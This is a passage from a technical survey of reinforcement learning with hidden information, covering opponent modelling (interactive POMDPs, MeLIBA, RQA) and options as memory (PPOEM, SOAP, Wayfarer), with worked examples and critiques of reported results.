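$$b'(\lambda) \propto p(v \mid s,\lambda)\,b(\lambda)$$

The value of being in state $s$ with belief $b$ is then

$$V_s(b) = \max_u \sum_v p(v \mid s,b)\Big[r_s(u,v) + \phi \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,u,v)\,V_{s'}(b')\Big]$$

Here $u$ is the agent's own action, $p(v \mid s,b)$ is the other agent's behaviour averaged over the belief, and $\phi$ discounts future reward. The future value depends on the updated belief $b'$, so an action's value includes the benefit of what it reveals about the other agent's strategy. The problem has the same structure as a BAMDP, except that the other agent's strategy is unknown instead of the environment's rules.

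Updating this belief is fairly easy, since the agent only has to count how often the other agent has chosen each action in each state. Planning is much harder, because the number of candidate plans grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, as it does in a POMDP. Hoang and Low reduced the computation by planning only for a sample of reachable beliefs. Their method needs an expert to write a suitable model of behaviour, such as a formula for how human drivers keep their distance.

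The interactive POMDP of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, also allows for what the other agent believes. Its hidden state combines the physical state with a model of the other agent, which may itself include beliefs about the first agent. In their two-player version of the tiger problem, each player hears growls, and a creak if the other opens a door. To predict whether the other will open a door, a player must solve the other's decision problem under every model it considers possible. If the other player is modelling the first in turn, each of those problems contains more problems to solve. With $M$ models at each of $l$ levels, there are roughly $M^l$ POMDPs to solve, or a thousand for ten models and three levels. Even one POMDP can be intractable. If the nesting never stops, an algorithm can only approximate the solution.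 Stopping at a fixed level avoids this, but the agent may then mispredict an opponent that reasons more deeply.

### Character and mental state

MeLIBA, short for Meta Learning Interactive Bayesian Agents, replaces these calculations with trained networks, much as variBAD does for unknown tasks. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) describes each of the other agents with two latent variables. The first, $m$, is called the agent's character and stays the same throughout the game, while the second, $m_t$, is called its mental state and can change at every step. Both terms come from Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), whose network learned to predict other agents by watching them but did not interact with them.

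MeLIBA assumes that these two variables contain everything about the history $\tau_{:t}$ that affects the other agent's next action $u_t$:

$$a(u_t \mid \tau_{:t}) = a(u_t \mid s_t, m, m_t)$$

The mental state could be a count of how often others have cooperated, or it could represent the other agent's beliefs about everyone else. MeLIBA therefore only has to learn a vector that predicts what the other agent will do, however that agent reasons, and doesn't need to solve a nested set of decision problems.

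The encoder is a recurrent network that receives the states, all agents' actions and the controlled agent's own rewards. It outputs a Gaussian over both latents, taking $m$ from an early layer and $m_t$ from a deeper one. The decoder predicts the other agent's actions for the rest of the game. For a recorded game of $H$ steps, the encoder and decoder maximise, in essence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m,m_t\mid\tau_{:t})}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{H-1}\log p(u_k \mid s_k,m,m_k)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m,m_t\mid\tau_{:t})\,\big\|\,q(m,m_t\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

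The encoder supplies only the current mental state, but the other agent's later actions depend on its later mental states $m_k$, so the decoder is also recurrent. It starts from the encoder's output and updates its own memory as the recorded game continues.

As in variBAD, the second term penalises changes from the previous estimate. It applies to both latents, so it also discourages changes in the mental state, which is supposed to change. Zintgraf and colleagues gave this term a weight of only 0.05, which should limit this effect.

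The policy works as in variBAD, except that it receives the means and variances of both latents. MeLIBA differs from variBAD mainly in that it has a changing latent, uses a recurrent decoder, and predicts other agents' actions instead of rewards and states.

### The Game of Chicken

In the Game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 1. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8.

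Zintgraf and colleagues designed three opponents that follow versions of tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's recent behaviour. One swerves if the agent swerved in the previous round, another swerves only after the agent has swerved twice in a row, and the third only after three times in a row. The agent plays 13 rounds against an opponent drawn at random.

The best strategy is to swerve until the opponent swerves too, which reveals its type. The opponent will then swerve again in the next round, so the agent can go straight and collect 8. This resets the opponent's count, and the agent has to swerve the required number of times before it can collect another 8. Working through the rounds gives these returns:

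| Swerves the opponent needs | Round in which both first swerve | Cycle after the first 8 | Return over 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Swerve once, go straight | 49 |
| 2 | 3 | Swerve twice, go straight | 33 |
| 3 | 4 | Swerve three times, go straight | 25 |

The average is 35.7. An agent that treated every opponent as the third type would average only 28, so adapting raises the return. But even an agent that knew its opponent from the start could not exceed the returns in the table. Twelve rounds make a whole number of cycles against each opponent, which leaves one spare round for the joint swerve. The game therefore tests whether an agent can identify its opponent and keep count. Unlike the signal problem, it does not test whether the agent will give up reward for information.

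MeLIBA learned this strategy. Zintgraf and colleagues limited each latent to a single number so they could plot it during play. The permanent latent separated the three opponents within a step or two, about as soon as their behaviour differed. Its variance started high and fell as the agent learned more. The changing latent counted swerves.

A version with only the permanent latent, called MeLIBA-m, failed. Its decoder had no memory and had to predict each move from $m$ and the latest actions. Suppose the opponent swerves after the agent has swerved twice in a row, and the agent has just swerved. The opponent will go straight if that was the first swerve and swerve if it was the second, but the latest actions don't show which it was. The encoder could put the current count of swerves into $m$, but $m$ stays fixed while the count keeps changing, so this would help the decoder predict only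 the next move.

Two more ablations suggest that the decoder's memory mattered more than the split between character and mental state. A version with only the changing latent and a recurrent decoder also solved the game. So did a version without the layered structure, although its permanent latent took over some of the counting. Separate latents made the agent's belief easier to interpret, but they weren't necessary for a high return.

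LIOM, an earlier method by two of LIAM's creators, Papoudakis and Albrecht, did worse than MeLIBA-m. It also lacks a changing latent and a recurrent decoder, and its policy receives a random sample from the belief instead of the means and variances. Zintgraf and colleagues think the sampling noise made PPO unstable, especially with so few latent dimensions. LIOM improved when they used ten dimensions or let the gradient of the return reach the encoder, but it still did not solve the game.

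RL², the recurrent policy trained only for return, quickly learned the Bayes-optimal strategy. It had a memory of 128 numbers, while MeLIBA's policy received its belief through two latent dimensions. The Chicken results therefore show that building in the wrong model can cause problems, but they provide no evidence that an agent needs an explicit model.

### Treasure Hunt

Zintgraf and colleagues used a second game, Treasure Hunt, to test whether predicting the other agent improves on a recurrent policy. Two agents move around a 10-by-10 grid for 100 steps, collecting coloured coins and taking them to banks. The reward is 0.1 for picking up a coin, 1 for delivering it to the bank of the right colour, −1 for delivering it to the wrong bank, and −0.1 for a collision. New coins appear at random positions after each delivery.

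The partner follows one of three hand-written rules. Two each specialise in one colour, and the third alternates between colours. The partner waits if no suitable coin is available. The agent therefore does best if it works out which colour its partner is after and collects the other.

The table gives average returns over three seeds, with 95% confidence intervals in the last column.

| Method | Return | Interval |
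|---|---|---|
| MeLIBA | 10.1 | ±0.1 |
| MeLIBA-m | 10.0 | ±0.2 |
| LIOM | 10.2 | ±0.05 |
| RL² | 7.7 | ±0.3 |
| Average policy, which cannot adapt | 1.3 | ±0.9 |

All three methods with an explicit model clearly beat RL², but the changing latent made no difference, even though one partner switches colours. A permanent latent can represent both the partner's type and the last coin it collected. The decoder's predictions are then right until the partner collects its next coin, which is apparently far enough ahead for the policy. Sampling did not hurt LIOM here either, so the evidence against sampling comes only from Chicken.

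The paper contradicts itself about RL². It first says that RL² beat the average policy, which agrees with the table, but later says that RL² failed to outperform "the feed-forward policy", meaning one without memory. Both statements could be true if there were a second, stronger policy without memory, but the appendix lists training times for only one, called "Feedforward", which is almost certainly the average policy. The later statement is therefore probably a mistake.

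The mistake matters because Zintgraf and colleagues used that statement to interpret another test. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the partner's type from each agent's internal state. The probe was accurate with MeLIBA's latents but only partly successful with RL²'s memory, though its accuracy with RL² rose as the game went on. They suggested that RL² might have recognised its partner to some extent without learning to use the information. If RL² did beat the policy without memory, that argument loses its main support.

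The average policy is also too weak a baseline to show whether RL² adapts to its partner. A coin is worth 1.1 if the agent picks it up and delivers it correctly, so a return of 1.3 amounts to little more than one coin in 100 steps. Not knowing the partner's favourite colour shouldn't lower the return that much. The average policy probably never learned the basic task properly, so RL² could have beaten it without adapting.

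### When should explicit inference help?

Zintgraf and colleagues expect explicit inference to help most when the other agent's type is only weakly related to reward. In many single-agent tasks, such as variBAD's cheetah task, the reward almost reveals the hidden fact, so training for return directly trains a recurrent network to detect it.

In Treasure Hunt, a correctly delivered red coin earns the same reward whichever partner the agent has. The partner's type affects return only through the coins the partner takes and the time the agent wastes chasing those coins. A recurrent policy has to learn from this weak signal both to recognise its partner's type and to respond to it. MeLIBA's decoder loss trains the encoder on the partner's actions throughout the game, so the policy only has to learn how to respond.

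The two games fit this explanation. In Chicken, the opponent's moves immediately change the agent's payoff, and RL² did as well as MeLIBA. In Treasure Hunt, the link between the other agent's moves and the agent's payoff is looser, and RL² did worse than MeLIBA. But the games also differ in length, size and number of actions, any of which could have made Treasure Hunt harder for RL². A better test would change only how strongly the partner's type affects reward. VariBAD also beat RL² on several robot tasks where reward revealed the task quickly, so a loose link to reward cannot be the only reason explicit inference helps.

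### Full observability and fresh opponents

MeLIBA needs to observe the full state and every other agent's actions, both in training and in use. LIAM was designed for agents without that access, but it has no separate latent for another agent's changing mental state. Combining the two is hard because an agent that misses some of what its opponent observes can't be sure what the opponent is reacting to.

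*Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning in Large Partially Observable Environments*, by Schwartz and Kurniawati, addresses this with a joint belief over the environment's state, the other agent's policy and its history. The number of possible histories grows exponentially, so the planner uses a sample of them. It can handle problems with about $10^{14}$ states, but it needs a simulator while acting and a fixed list of policies the other agent might follow, neither of which MeLIBA needs once trained.

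MeLIBA's opponents also carry nothing over from one game to the next, although they can adapt during the 13 rounds of Chicken. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that a third latent could represent how an opponent learns across games. The agent would then have to consider how its actions in one game affect what the opponent learns for later games, which they leave to future work. Their experiments used only three hand-written agents per game for both training and testing, so the results provide little evidence about how MeLIBA would handle unfamiliar opponents.

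### Co-players that keep learning

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA) also uses a latent model of another agent, but its co-player may keep learning throughout their interaction. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues designed it for games where both players would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other (*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, 2026). RQA responds to the co-player's behaviour in a way that makes cooperation more rewarding to learn, without trying to infer the co-player's learning rule.

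A recurrent encoder maps the recent history to a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent draws a latent vector $z$. A second network, $\gamma$, uses $z$ to predict how the co-player will respond to each action the agent might take. The training loss penalises sudden changes in $z$ but allows gradual drift, which suits a co-player whose policy is changing.

The agent also learns a function $Q(s,a_i,a_j)$, the return it expects if it plays $a_i$ and the co-player plays $a_j$. To learn a cooperative policy, it adds a second term in which the two players swap roles:

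$$Q^C(s,a_i,a_j) = Q(s,a_i,a_j) + \alpha\,Q\big(s,\gamma(a_i,s,z),a_i\big)$$

The added term estimates the co-player's return without seeing its rewards, by assuming that the co-player values outcomes much as the agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Take a single round with $\alpha = 1$. If the agent predicts cooperation, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting 4 + 0 = 4. If it predicts defection, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. It cooperates either way, which makes it easy to exploit. Against a PPO agent that kept learning, the purely cooperative version earned 0.7 per round while the PPO agent earned 3.7.

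RQA therefore also learns a defecting policy by subtracting the second term instead of adding it. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how far the co-player's actions fall short of what it expects from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, then cooperates again.

Morri and colleagues paired this switching agent with a PPO agent in three repeated games. In the stag hunt, hunting together gives the highest reward, but hunting alone brings a loss. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and the player with the lower number gets a bonus taken from the other's reward. The table gives the two players' combined reward per round.

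| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO and pretrained RQA | PPO and RQA, both learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

RQA taught a self-interested learner to cooperate almost perfectly in two of the games, even while its own policies were still changing. When both agents were learning, the gain in the traveller's dilemma was smaller, and it was also less certain because the results varied widely between runs.

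Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a small grid game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Two PPO agents earned a combined 14, a PPO agent paired with the switching version of RQA earned 16, and one paired with the purely cooperative version earned 18. The order is uncertain because there were only five runs, with standard deviations of up to 5. It is plausible, though, because the main difficulty in this game is dividing the work, and a punished co-player has less time to clean.

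RQA has so far been limited to two players who both observe the full state. Its role-swapping term also requires them to have the same actions and broadly similar incentives. RQA worked in versions of the three repeated games where the payoffs were unequal, but the assumption behind that term would fail if the co-player's incentives were quite different.

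## PPOEM and SOAP: options as memory

The latent variables in the earlier sections represent something outside the agent, such as a task, a position or a partner's strategy. A latent variable can also represent the agent's own current plan. If the agent chose that plan because of something it saw earlier, it can keep acting on that information just by sticking to the plan.

In *SOAP-RL*, Ishida and Henriques (2024) tested whether plans of this kind, called options, can serve as memory. They derived two training methods, PPOEM and SOAP, and compared them with older option methods and a recurrent policy. Neither PPOEM nor SOAP has a decoder or a loss for predicting the world.

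### What an option is

Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced options in 1999. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines an option by three parts. An initiation function determines where the agent may start the option, a sub-policy picks the actions while the option is active, and a termination function gives the probability that it ends in each state. A separate policy over options chooses which one to start.

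Usually the sub-policy keeps control until its option terminates, and then the policy over options chooses again. Options last for different numbers of steps, so the time between these choices varies. An MDP with this property is called a semi-Markov decision process.

Most research on options has aimed at faster learning. Klissarov and colleagues list better exploration, easier credit assignment and reuse of skills among the benefits, and point out that single actions are always enough to express an optimal policy in an MDP. When information is hidden and the policy reacts only to the current observation, single actions may not be enough, and options can raise the best achievable return by adding memory.

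In Ishida and Henriques' test problem, the agent starts at the left end of a corridor, in a cell that is blue or red with equal probability. The corridor forks at the far end, where one branch gives a reward of +1 and the other −1, depending on the colour of the starting cell. The agent sees only the colour of the cell it is in. Its two actions, up and down, both move it one cell to the right until it reaches the fork.

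Without memory, the agent can't average a return above 0. With two options, "go up at the fork" and "go down at the fork", it can choose one when it sees the first cell and keep it until the end, for a return of 1.

### A record of the plan

In this solution, the active option depends on the starting colour only through the agent's policy. Suppose some corridors started with a green cell, and green, like blue, meant that the upper branch was the good one. The agent would then choose the same option after either colour, and nobody could recover the colour from the option. This does no harm in the corridor, where the same action is right for both colours, but the agent would fail if a later part of the task depended on telling them apart.

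An option already contains the response, whereas a belief describes the world and leaves the response to the policy. Options are therefore compact, but one learned for one purpose may hold nothing useful for another.

### Option-Critic and Double Actor-Critic

Option-Critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup published in 2017, learns sub-policies and termination functions from return alone. It estimates the value of continuing with each option in each state, and training makes the active option more likely to terminate where another option has a higher estimated value. Ishida and Henriques used a later version, PPOC, which trains with PPO.

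Option-Critic can represent the solution to the corridor, since an option that never terminates would last until the fork, but this solution is hard to learn. When an option ends, the policy over options picks a new one from the current observation alone, so the information the old option carried is lost. If an untrained network terminates its option with probability one half at each step, the chance that the first option lasts 20 steps is about one in a million.

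The values have a similar problem. Until the agent starts to choose different options after blue and red, each option is paired with both colours equally often, so neither option looks better. But the agent has no reason to choose differently until the options' values differ. Ishida and Henriques call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

Option methods also often collapse to a single option that handles everything. In a fully observed task this need not lower return, because one good policy is enough. In the corridor, however, the agent's only memory is its choice of option, so an agent with one option has no memory.

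Double Actor-Critic (DAC), by Zhang and Whiteson (2019), splits the problem into two MDPs, one for choosing options and one for choosing actions given the active option. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can then train the policies for both. In principle, the choice of option can depend on the previous option. But according to Ishida and Henriques, the original implementation separates termination from selection much as Option-Critic does, so the new option can't depend fully on the previous one.

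### Hidden Markov models and the forward-backward algorithm

PPOEM and SOAP both treat the option as the hidden state of a hidden Markov model, in which each hidden state depends only on the one before it. For example, if the exits in the signal problem swap places with probability 0.1 before each new signal, the good exit is the hidden state and the signals are the visible data.

The forward-backward algorithm computes the probability of each hidden state in two passes. The forward pass is the usual belief update, which gives left a probability of 0.80 after one signal for left.

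The backward pass then revises the earlier estimates using later data. Suppose the next signal is for right. That signal had a probability of 0.26 if left was good at the time of the first signal, and 0.74 if right was. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.26 and 0.20 by 0.74 gives 0.208 and 0.148, so the probability that left was good at the first signal falls to 0.58.

When the model's rules are also unknown, expectation maximisation alternates between inferring the hidden states and adjusting the rules to fit them. Daniel and colleagues applied this to options in 2016.

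It may seem odd to call the agent's own option hidden, since the agent could simply write down which one it picked. PPOEM and SOAP instead keep a probability for every option. Let $o_t$ be the observation, $a_t$ the action and $z_t$ the option at step $t$. A sub-policy $\pi$ chooses the action, and an option policy $\psi$ chooses the next option:

$$p(a_t,z_{t+1}\mid o_t,z_t)=\pi(a_t\mid o_t,z_t)\,\psi(z_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t,z_t)$$

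Unlike Option-Critic's policy over options, $\psi$ takes the current option as input, so it can keep that option or move from one stage of a task to the next.

Let $\zeta_t(z)$ be the probability that option $z$ is active, given what the agent has observed and done so far. This forward distribution starts out equal for all options. After each action,

$$\alpha_t=\sum_z \zeta_t(z)\,\pi(a_t\mid o_t,z),\qquad \zeta_{t+1}(z')=\frac{1}{\alpha_t}\sum_z \zeta_t(z)\,p(a_t,z'\mid o_t,z)$$

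Here $\alpha_t$ is the overall probability of the action the agent took. Dividing by it at every step stops the numbers from shrinking towards zero over a long episode, a problem that Ishida and Henriques say earlier work had not dealt with.

The update has the form of Bayes' rule, but its hypotheses are the agent's own options and its evidence includes the agent's own actions. A probability of 0.80 for "go up at the fork" means that the agent will probably go up, not that it is 80% sure the first cell was blue.

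The forward distribution keeps information only if the options are stable. Suppose the agent picks the right option at the start, both options act alike inside the corridor, and $\psi$ switches between them with probability 0.05 at each step. The probability of the right option falls to 0.86 after three steps, 0.67 after ten and 0.56 after twenty. If the sub-policies always follow their plan at the fork, the expected return would be 0.73, 0.35 and 0.12 respectively.

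### PPOEM: assigning options in hindsight

PPOEM stands for proximal policy optimisation via expectation maximisation. It waits until an episode is over and then runs a backward pass:

$$\beta_t(z)=\frac{1}{\alpha_t}\sum_{z'}p(a_t,z'\mid o_t,z)\,\beta_{t+1}(z')$$

The factor $\beta_t(z)$ starts at 1 at the end of the episode. It is large if option $z$ would make the rest of the episode likely. Combining it with the forward distribution gives the probability of each pair of successive options, given the whole trajectory $\tau$:

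$$p(z_t,z_{t+1}\mid\tau)=\frac{\zeta_t(z_t)\,p(a_t,z_{t+1}\mid o_t,z_t)\,\beta_{t+1}(z_{t+1})}{\alpha_t}$$

The gradient of the expected return $J$ is then

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\sum_{z_t,z_{t+1}}p(z_t,z_{t+1}\mid\tau)\,\nabla\log p(a_t,z_{t+1}\mid o_t,z_t)\Big]$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of the episode. Ordinary expectation maximisation would make everything that happened more likely. Here, each choice counts in proportion to the return as well as to the probability that the agent was using those options.

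In practice, PPOEM replaces the return with an advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. It estimates a separate advantage for each option and passes these estimates back through the episode using the option probabilities computed in hindsight. PPO then updates the policy.

However, an agent in the middle of an episode can use only what has already happened. Suppose that in the corridor the agent has probability 0.5 on each option, and that it goes up 90% of the time under "go up" and 10% of the time under "go down". If it then goes up, the backward pass gives "go up" a probability of 0.9, and if options never switch, this applies to the whole corridor. PPOEM therefore learns from much clearer option assignments than the agent had when it was acting. VariBAD also trains on later data, but only as targets for its decoder.

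### SOAP: passing option advantages back

SOAP, short for sequential option advantage propagation, uses only the forward distribution to decide which options are active. It starts from the probability of the actions the agent took:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\alpha_t\Big]$$

$\alpha_t$ depends on $\zeta_t$, which depends on every earlier option choice, so the gradient has to propagate back through the episode. Recurrent networks normally do this with backpropagation through time, which requires storing the network's calculations for every step. SOAP uses a formula instead, so its neural network only has to process one observation at a time.

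Let $\bar A_t$ be the advantage at step $t$, averaged over options according to $\zeta_t$. Working backwards from the end of the episode, SOAP computes two quantities:

$$G_t(z')=\bar A_t+U_{t+1}(z')-\sum_{z''}\zeta_{t+1}(z'')\,U_{t+1}(z''),\qquad U_t(z)=\frac{1}{\alpha_t}\sum_{z'}G_t(z')\,p(a_t,z'\mid o_t,z)$$

$G_t(z')$ is the credit for moving into option $z'$, and at the last step it equals $\bar A_t$. The utility $U_t(z)$ measures how much being in option $z$ contributed to what came later. Its formula is the same as PPOEM's backward pass, with $G$ in place of $\beta$. The policy update weights each combination of action and next option by $\zeta_t(z)\,G_t(z')/\alpha_t$.

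In the corridor example, suppose the agent started in a blue cell, has probability 0.5 on each option, goes up and earns 1 when it expected 0. With the same sub-policies as before, the utility at the fork is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for "go up" and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for "go down". The average is 1, so "go up" gets 0.8 more credit than average and "go down" gets 0.8 less. If the options act alike inside the corridor and never switch, this difference reaches the first cell unchanged, and the agent becomes more likely to choose "go up" after blue.

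The calculation also shows two ways learning can stall. If $\psi$ switches options with probability 0.05 at each step, only 12% of the difference remains after 20 steps. If both options are equally likely to go up at the fork, their utilities are equal and there is no difference to pass back.

Ishida and Henriques suggest that PPOEM does worse in long corridors because its objective does not match the real one. But the return depends on what the agent did, not on which option led it to do so, so the derivations of PPOEM and SOAP start from the same expected return and, before any approximation, have equal gradients for every trajectory. The mismatch must therefore arise later, most likely when PPOEM uses hindsight to estimate its advantages and option values.

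SOAP is close to a recurrent policy. Its memory is the list of probabilities $\zeta_t$, which it updates at every step and trains only for return. Unlike an ordinary recurrent network, it must store its memory as probabilities over a few options.

### Results in the corridor

Ishida and Henriques compared six methods, all based on PPO. The methods that used options had four each. Plain PPO had no memory, and PPO-LSTM used a recurrent policy with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. They trained each method for 8,000 steps on a corridor of length 3, 40,000 steps on length 10 and 100,000 steps on length 20, which is a few thousand episodes in each case. The results are averages over five seeds.

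They also ran the methods on ten Atari games for 10 million steps and on six MuJoCo tasks for 1 million, with three seeds each. The table gives average returns for the corridor, where a perfect agent would earn 1. For Atari and MuJoCo, it gives average scores, scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and the best method on each task gets 1.

| Method | Corridor, length 3 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Atari | MuJoCo |
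|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no memory | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| PPO-LSTM | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| PPOC | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| DAC | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| PPOEM | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| SOAP | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

SOAP was clearly the best method in the longer corridors, but it didn't completely solve the longest one. Its return of 0.78 there means it took the right branch 89% of the time on average. The paper's main comparison obscures this because it scales scores relative to the best method, which gives SOAP 1.00 at every length. DAC also did better than the paper's discussion suggests. It beat PPO-LSTM at length 10 and came second at length 20, well ahead of PPOEM.

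PPO-LSTM matched SOAP in the shortest corridor and learned nothing in the longest. Ishida and Henriques suggest that an LSTM's memory can take so many values that small errors build up until it reaches states the policy has hardly trained on, and that this is less likely with only four options. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. LSTMs were designed to carry information over far more than 20 steps, so the failure is probably due more to the short training or the settings than to what an LSTM can represent.

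The settings favour some methods over others. All six methods used the hyperparameters recommended for PPO in a standard software library. Ishida and Henriques call this a fair comparison, and it shows that SOAP works without special tuning. But Ni and colleagues found that recurrent policies depend heavily on careful tuning, so results from one untuned LSTM are weak evidence about recurrent policies in general.

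### Results on Atari and MuJoCo

Plain PPO performed best on average on Atari and MuJoCo, as expected for tasks that need little memory. The Atari agents received several recent frames at once, and the MuJoCo tasks are close to fully observed. The experiments therefore test whether options hurt performance when the agent doesn't need them.

By that standard SOAP did well. It beat PPO on five of the ten Atari games and trailed on the other five, most of all on Seaquest, where it scored 952 against PPO's 1,540. On MuJoCo it beat PPO on Walker, matched it on Reacher and trailed on the other four tasks. PPOEM was much less stable, and some of its MuJoCo runs broke down partway through training.

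PPO-LSTM's results were uneven. It had the highest score of any method on LunarLander, a simple landing task, and beat SOAP on four Atari games and two MuJoCo tasks. But it reached only about a third of the best score on Beam Rider and Walker.

The claim that SOAP was the most robust method is fair if it means the most robust of the five methods with memory or options. SOAP had the best average of the five in all three groups of tasks, although its lead over DAC on Atari was small for an experiment with three seeds. The only evidence that it remembers well comes from the corridor, where the agent has to remember one of two colours. The agent sees the colour in the first cell without giving up any reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether SOAP would learn to give up reward for information, as the signal problem requires.

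### How much can options hold?

*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024), the thesis that includes this work, describes learned options as "discretised memory" that lets an agent tell apart situations that look the same. Four options can distinguish only four cases, or two yes-or-no facts, and each further fact doubles the number of options needed. Ten facts would need 1,024 options, each with a sub-policy to train. Ishida and Henriques name this as a limitation and suggest giving the agent several option variables at once, or continuous ones. They also note that SOAP needed many samples to find the right options even in the corridor.

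Ishida's thesis has an example of options as memory that didn't involve SOAP, in the much richer setting of a 2022 Minecraft competition. Agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen and build a house. The baseline agent was a large transformer with a memory of 6.4 seconds. When it was supposed to build a pen, it wandered and occasionally dropped fences, perhaps because it couldn't determine whether it was still exploring or already building.

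Ishida's agent, Voggite, switched to a second mode of behaviour after a hand-programmed trigger. In the pen and house tasks, for example, it moved less and built more after it first used an item. Voggite came third out of 63 teams.

The scores don't show that this switch was the reason. The largest improvements over the baseline were 0.66 points on the waterfall task and 0.64 on the cave task, and Voggite had no switch in the cave task. It did have one in the pen task but scored no better than the baseline there. Other changes, such as giving rare actions more weight in training, must explain a good part of the result.

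### Wayfarer: options from the structure of a game

In October 2026, option discovery produced strong results on difficult Atari games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that finds its options without using the game's score.

One of its networks learns features that change slowly as the agent plays. The agent's situations can be drawn as points in a graph, with strong links between those that often follow each other. Positions in the same room are closely linked, while two rooms may be joined only through a door. The smoothest features on this graph, which come from a matrix called the graph Laplacian, stay nearly constant within a room and change at the door.

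Wayfarer learns five features of this kind and turns each into two options, one rewarded for increasing the feature and the other for decreasing it. A second network learns the sub-policies, and a third uses the game's score to choose between an option and a single action.

Some slow changes have nothing to do with the agent. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the smoothest feature initially tracked the two slowest cars. Lintunen and Machado therefore also train the network to predict the agent's action from two observations a few steps apart. With this addition, the feature tracked the player's position.

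Wayfarer was tested on ten Atari games known for difficult exploration or long delays before reward. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 4,187 points, against 1,829 for DreamerV3, which plans with a learned model, and 40 or less for two standard agents without options. In a shorter experiment, removing options cut Wayfarer's median score by more than half.

These options help the agent explore and learn, but they don't address hidden information. Wayfarer's only other memory is a short stack of recent frames, and Lintunen and Machado list longer memory as future work. An option ends with probability 0.2 at each step, so it lasts five steps on average and has about a 1% chance of lasting 20. Once it ends, the next choice depends only on the recent frames. Wayfarer also tends to replace options with single actions as a room becomes familiar. This works when the screen shows everything relevant,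 but in the corridor it would remove the agent's only record of the starting colour.

### When commitment costs return

An agent that sticks to an option also loses return when circumstances change. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide this loss into two parts. The first comes from finishing an option after a better one has become available. The second comes from training on the assumption that the agent will always finish its options, which teaches it to choose the wrong ones.

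They illustrate both losses with a small gridworld in which every step gives a reward of −1 and chance events sometimes move the agent. The sub-policies are the same throughout.

| The choice of options was trained for | Return when finishing each option | Return when choosing again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing each option | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

With the same training, an agent that chooses again at every step takes one fewer step on average, and retraining it to choose this way removes three more. Liu and Jing prove that the returns follow this order, with possible ties, for any two-level agent of this kind in a Markov environment.

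The effect can be large. An Option-Critic agent was trained with four options on a grid of four connected rooms, where a third of the moves could slip in a random direction. It took 48.8 steps on average to reach the goal when it finished each option before choosing another, and 41.8 when the same policies chose again at every step. The average fell to 16.5 when the policy that picks options was trained for choosing at every step, though the agent still finished its options while collecting training data. Agents that chose again at every step from the start of training learned poorly because they lost the benefit of long options for exploration.

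Liu and Jing's theorem assumes that the current state contains everything relevant, so it doesn't cover hidden information. In the corridor, if the policy over options receives only the colour of the current cell, finishing the first option gives a return of 1, but following the advice to choose again at every step gives 0. Giving that policy a correct belief as input would restore the assumption, because the belief MDP is Markov.

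SOAP avoids much of this conflict because its option policy can change the option at every step while taking the previous option into account. The agent can therefore react to a chance event without necessarily losing earlier information, as long as its few options can represent both.

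## Recurrent policies trained only for return

SOAP's memory is a list of probabilities over a few options, whereas RL²'s recurrent network can store information in any form. Training for return alone determines what the network keeps. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method independently. It has since served mostly as the baseline for methods with explicit inference.

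### Learning inside the memory

RL² learns at two very different speeds. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights over thousands of tasks. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts quickly to a new task only through changes in its memory.

Duan and colleagues call a series of episodes in one task a trial. At each step the network receives the current state, its previous action, the resulting reward and a flag showing whether the episode has ended. It keeps its memory between episodes and clears it only when a new trial starts with a new task. It is trained only to maximize total reward over the trial. An agent trained to maximize reward in each episode separately would gain nothing from exploring in one episode to do better in the next.

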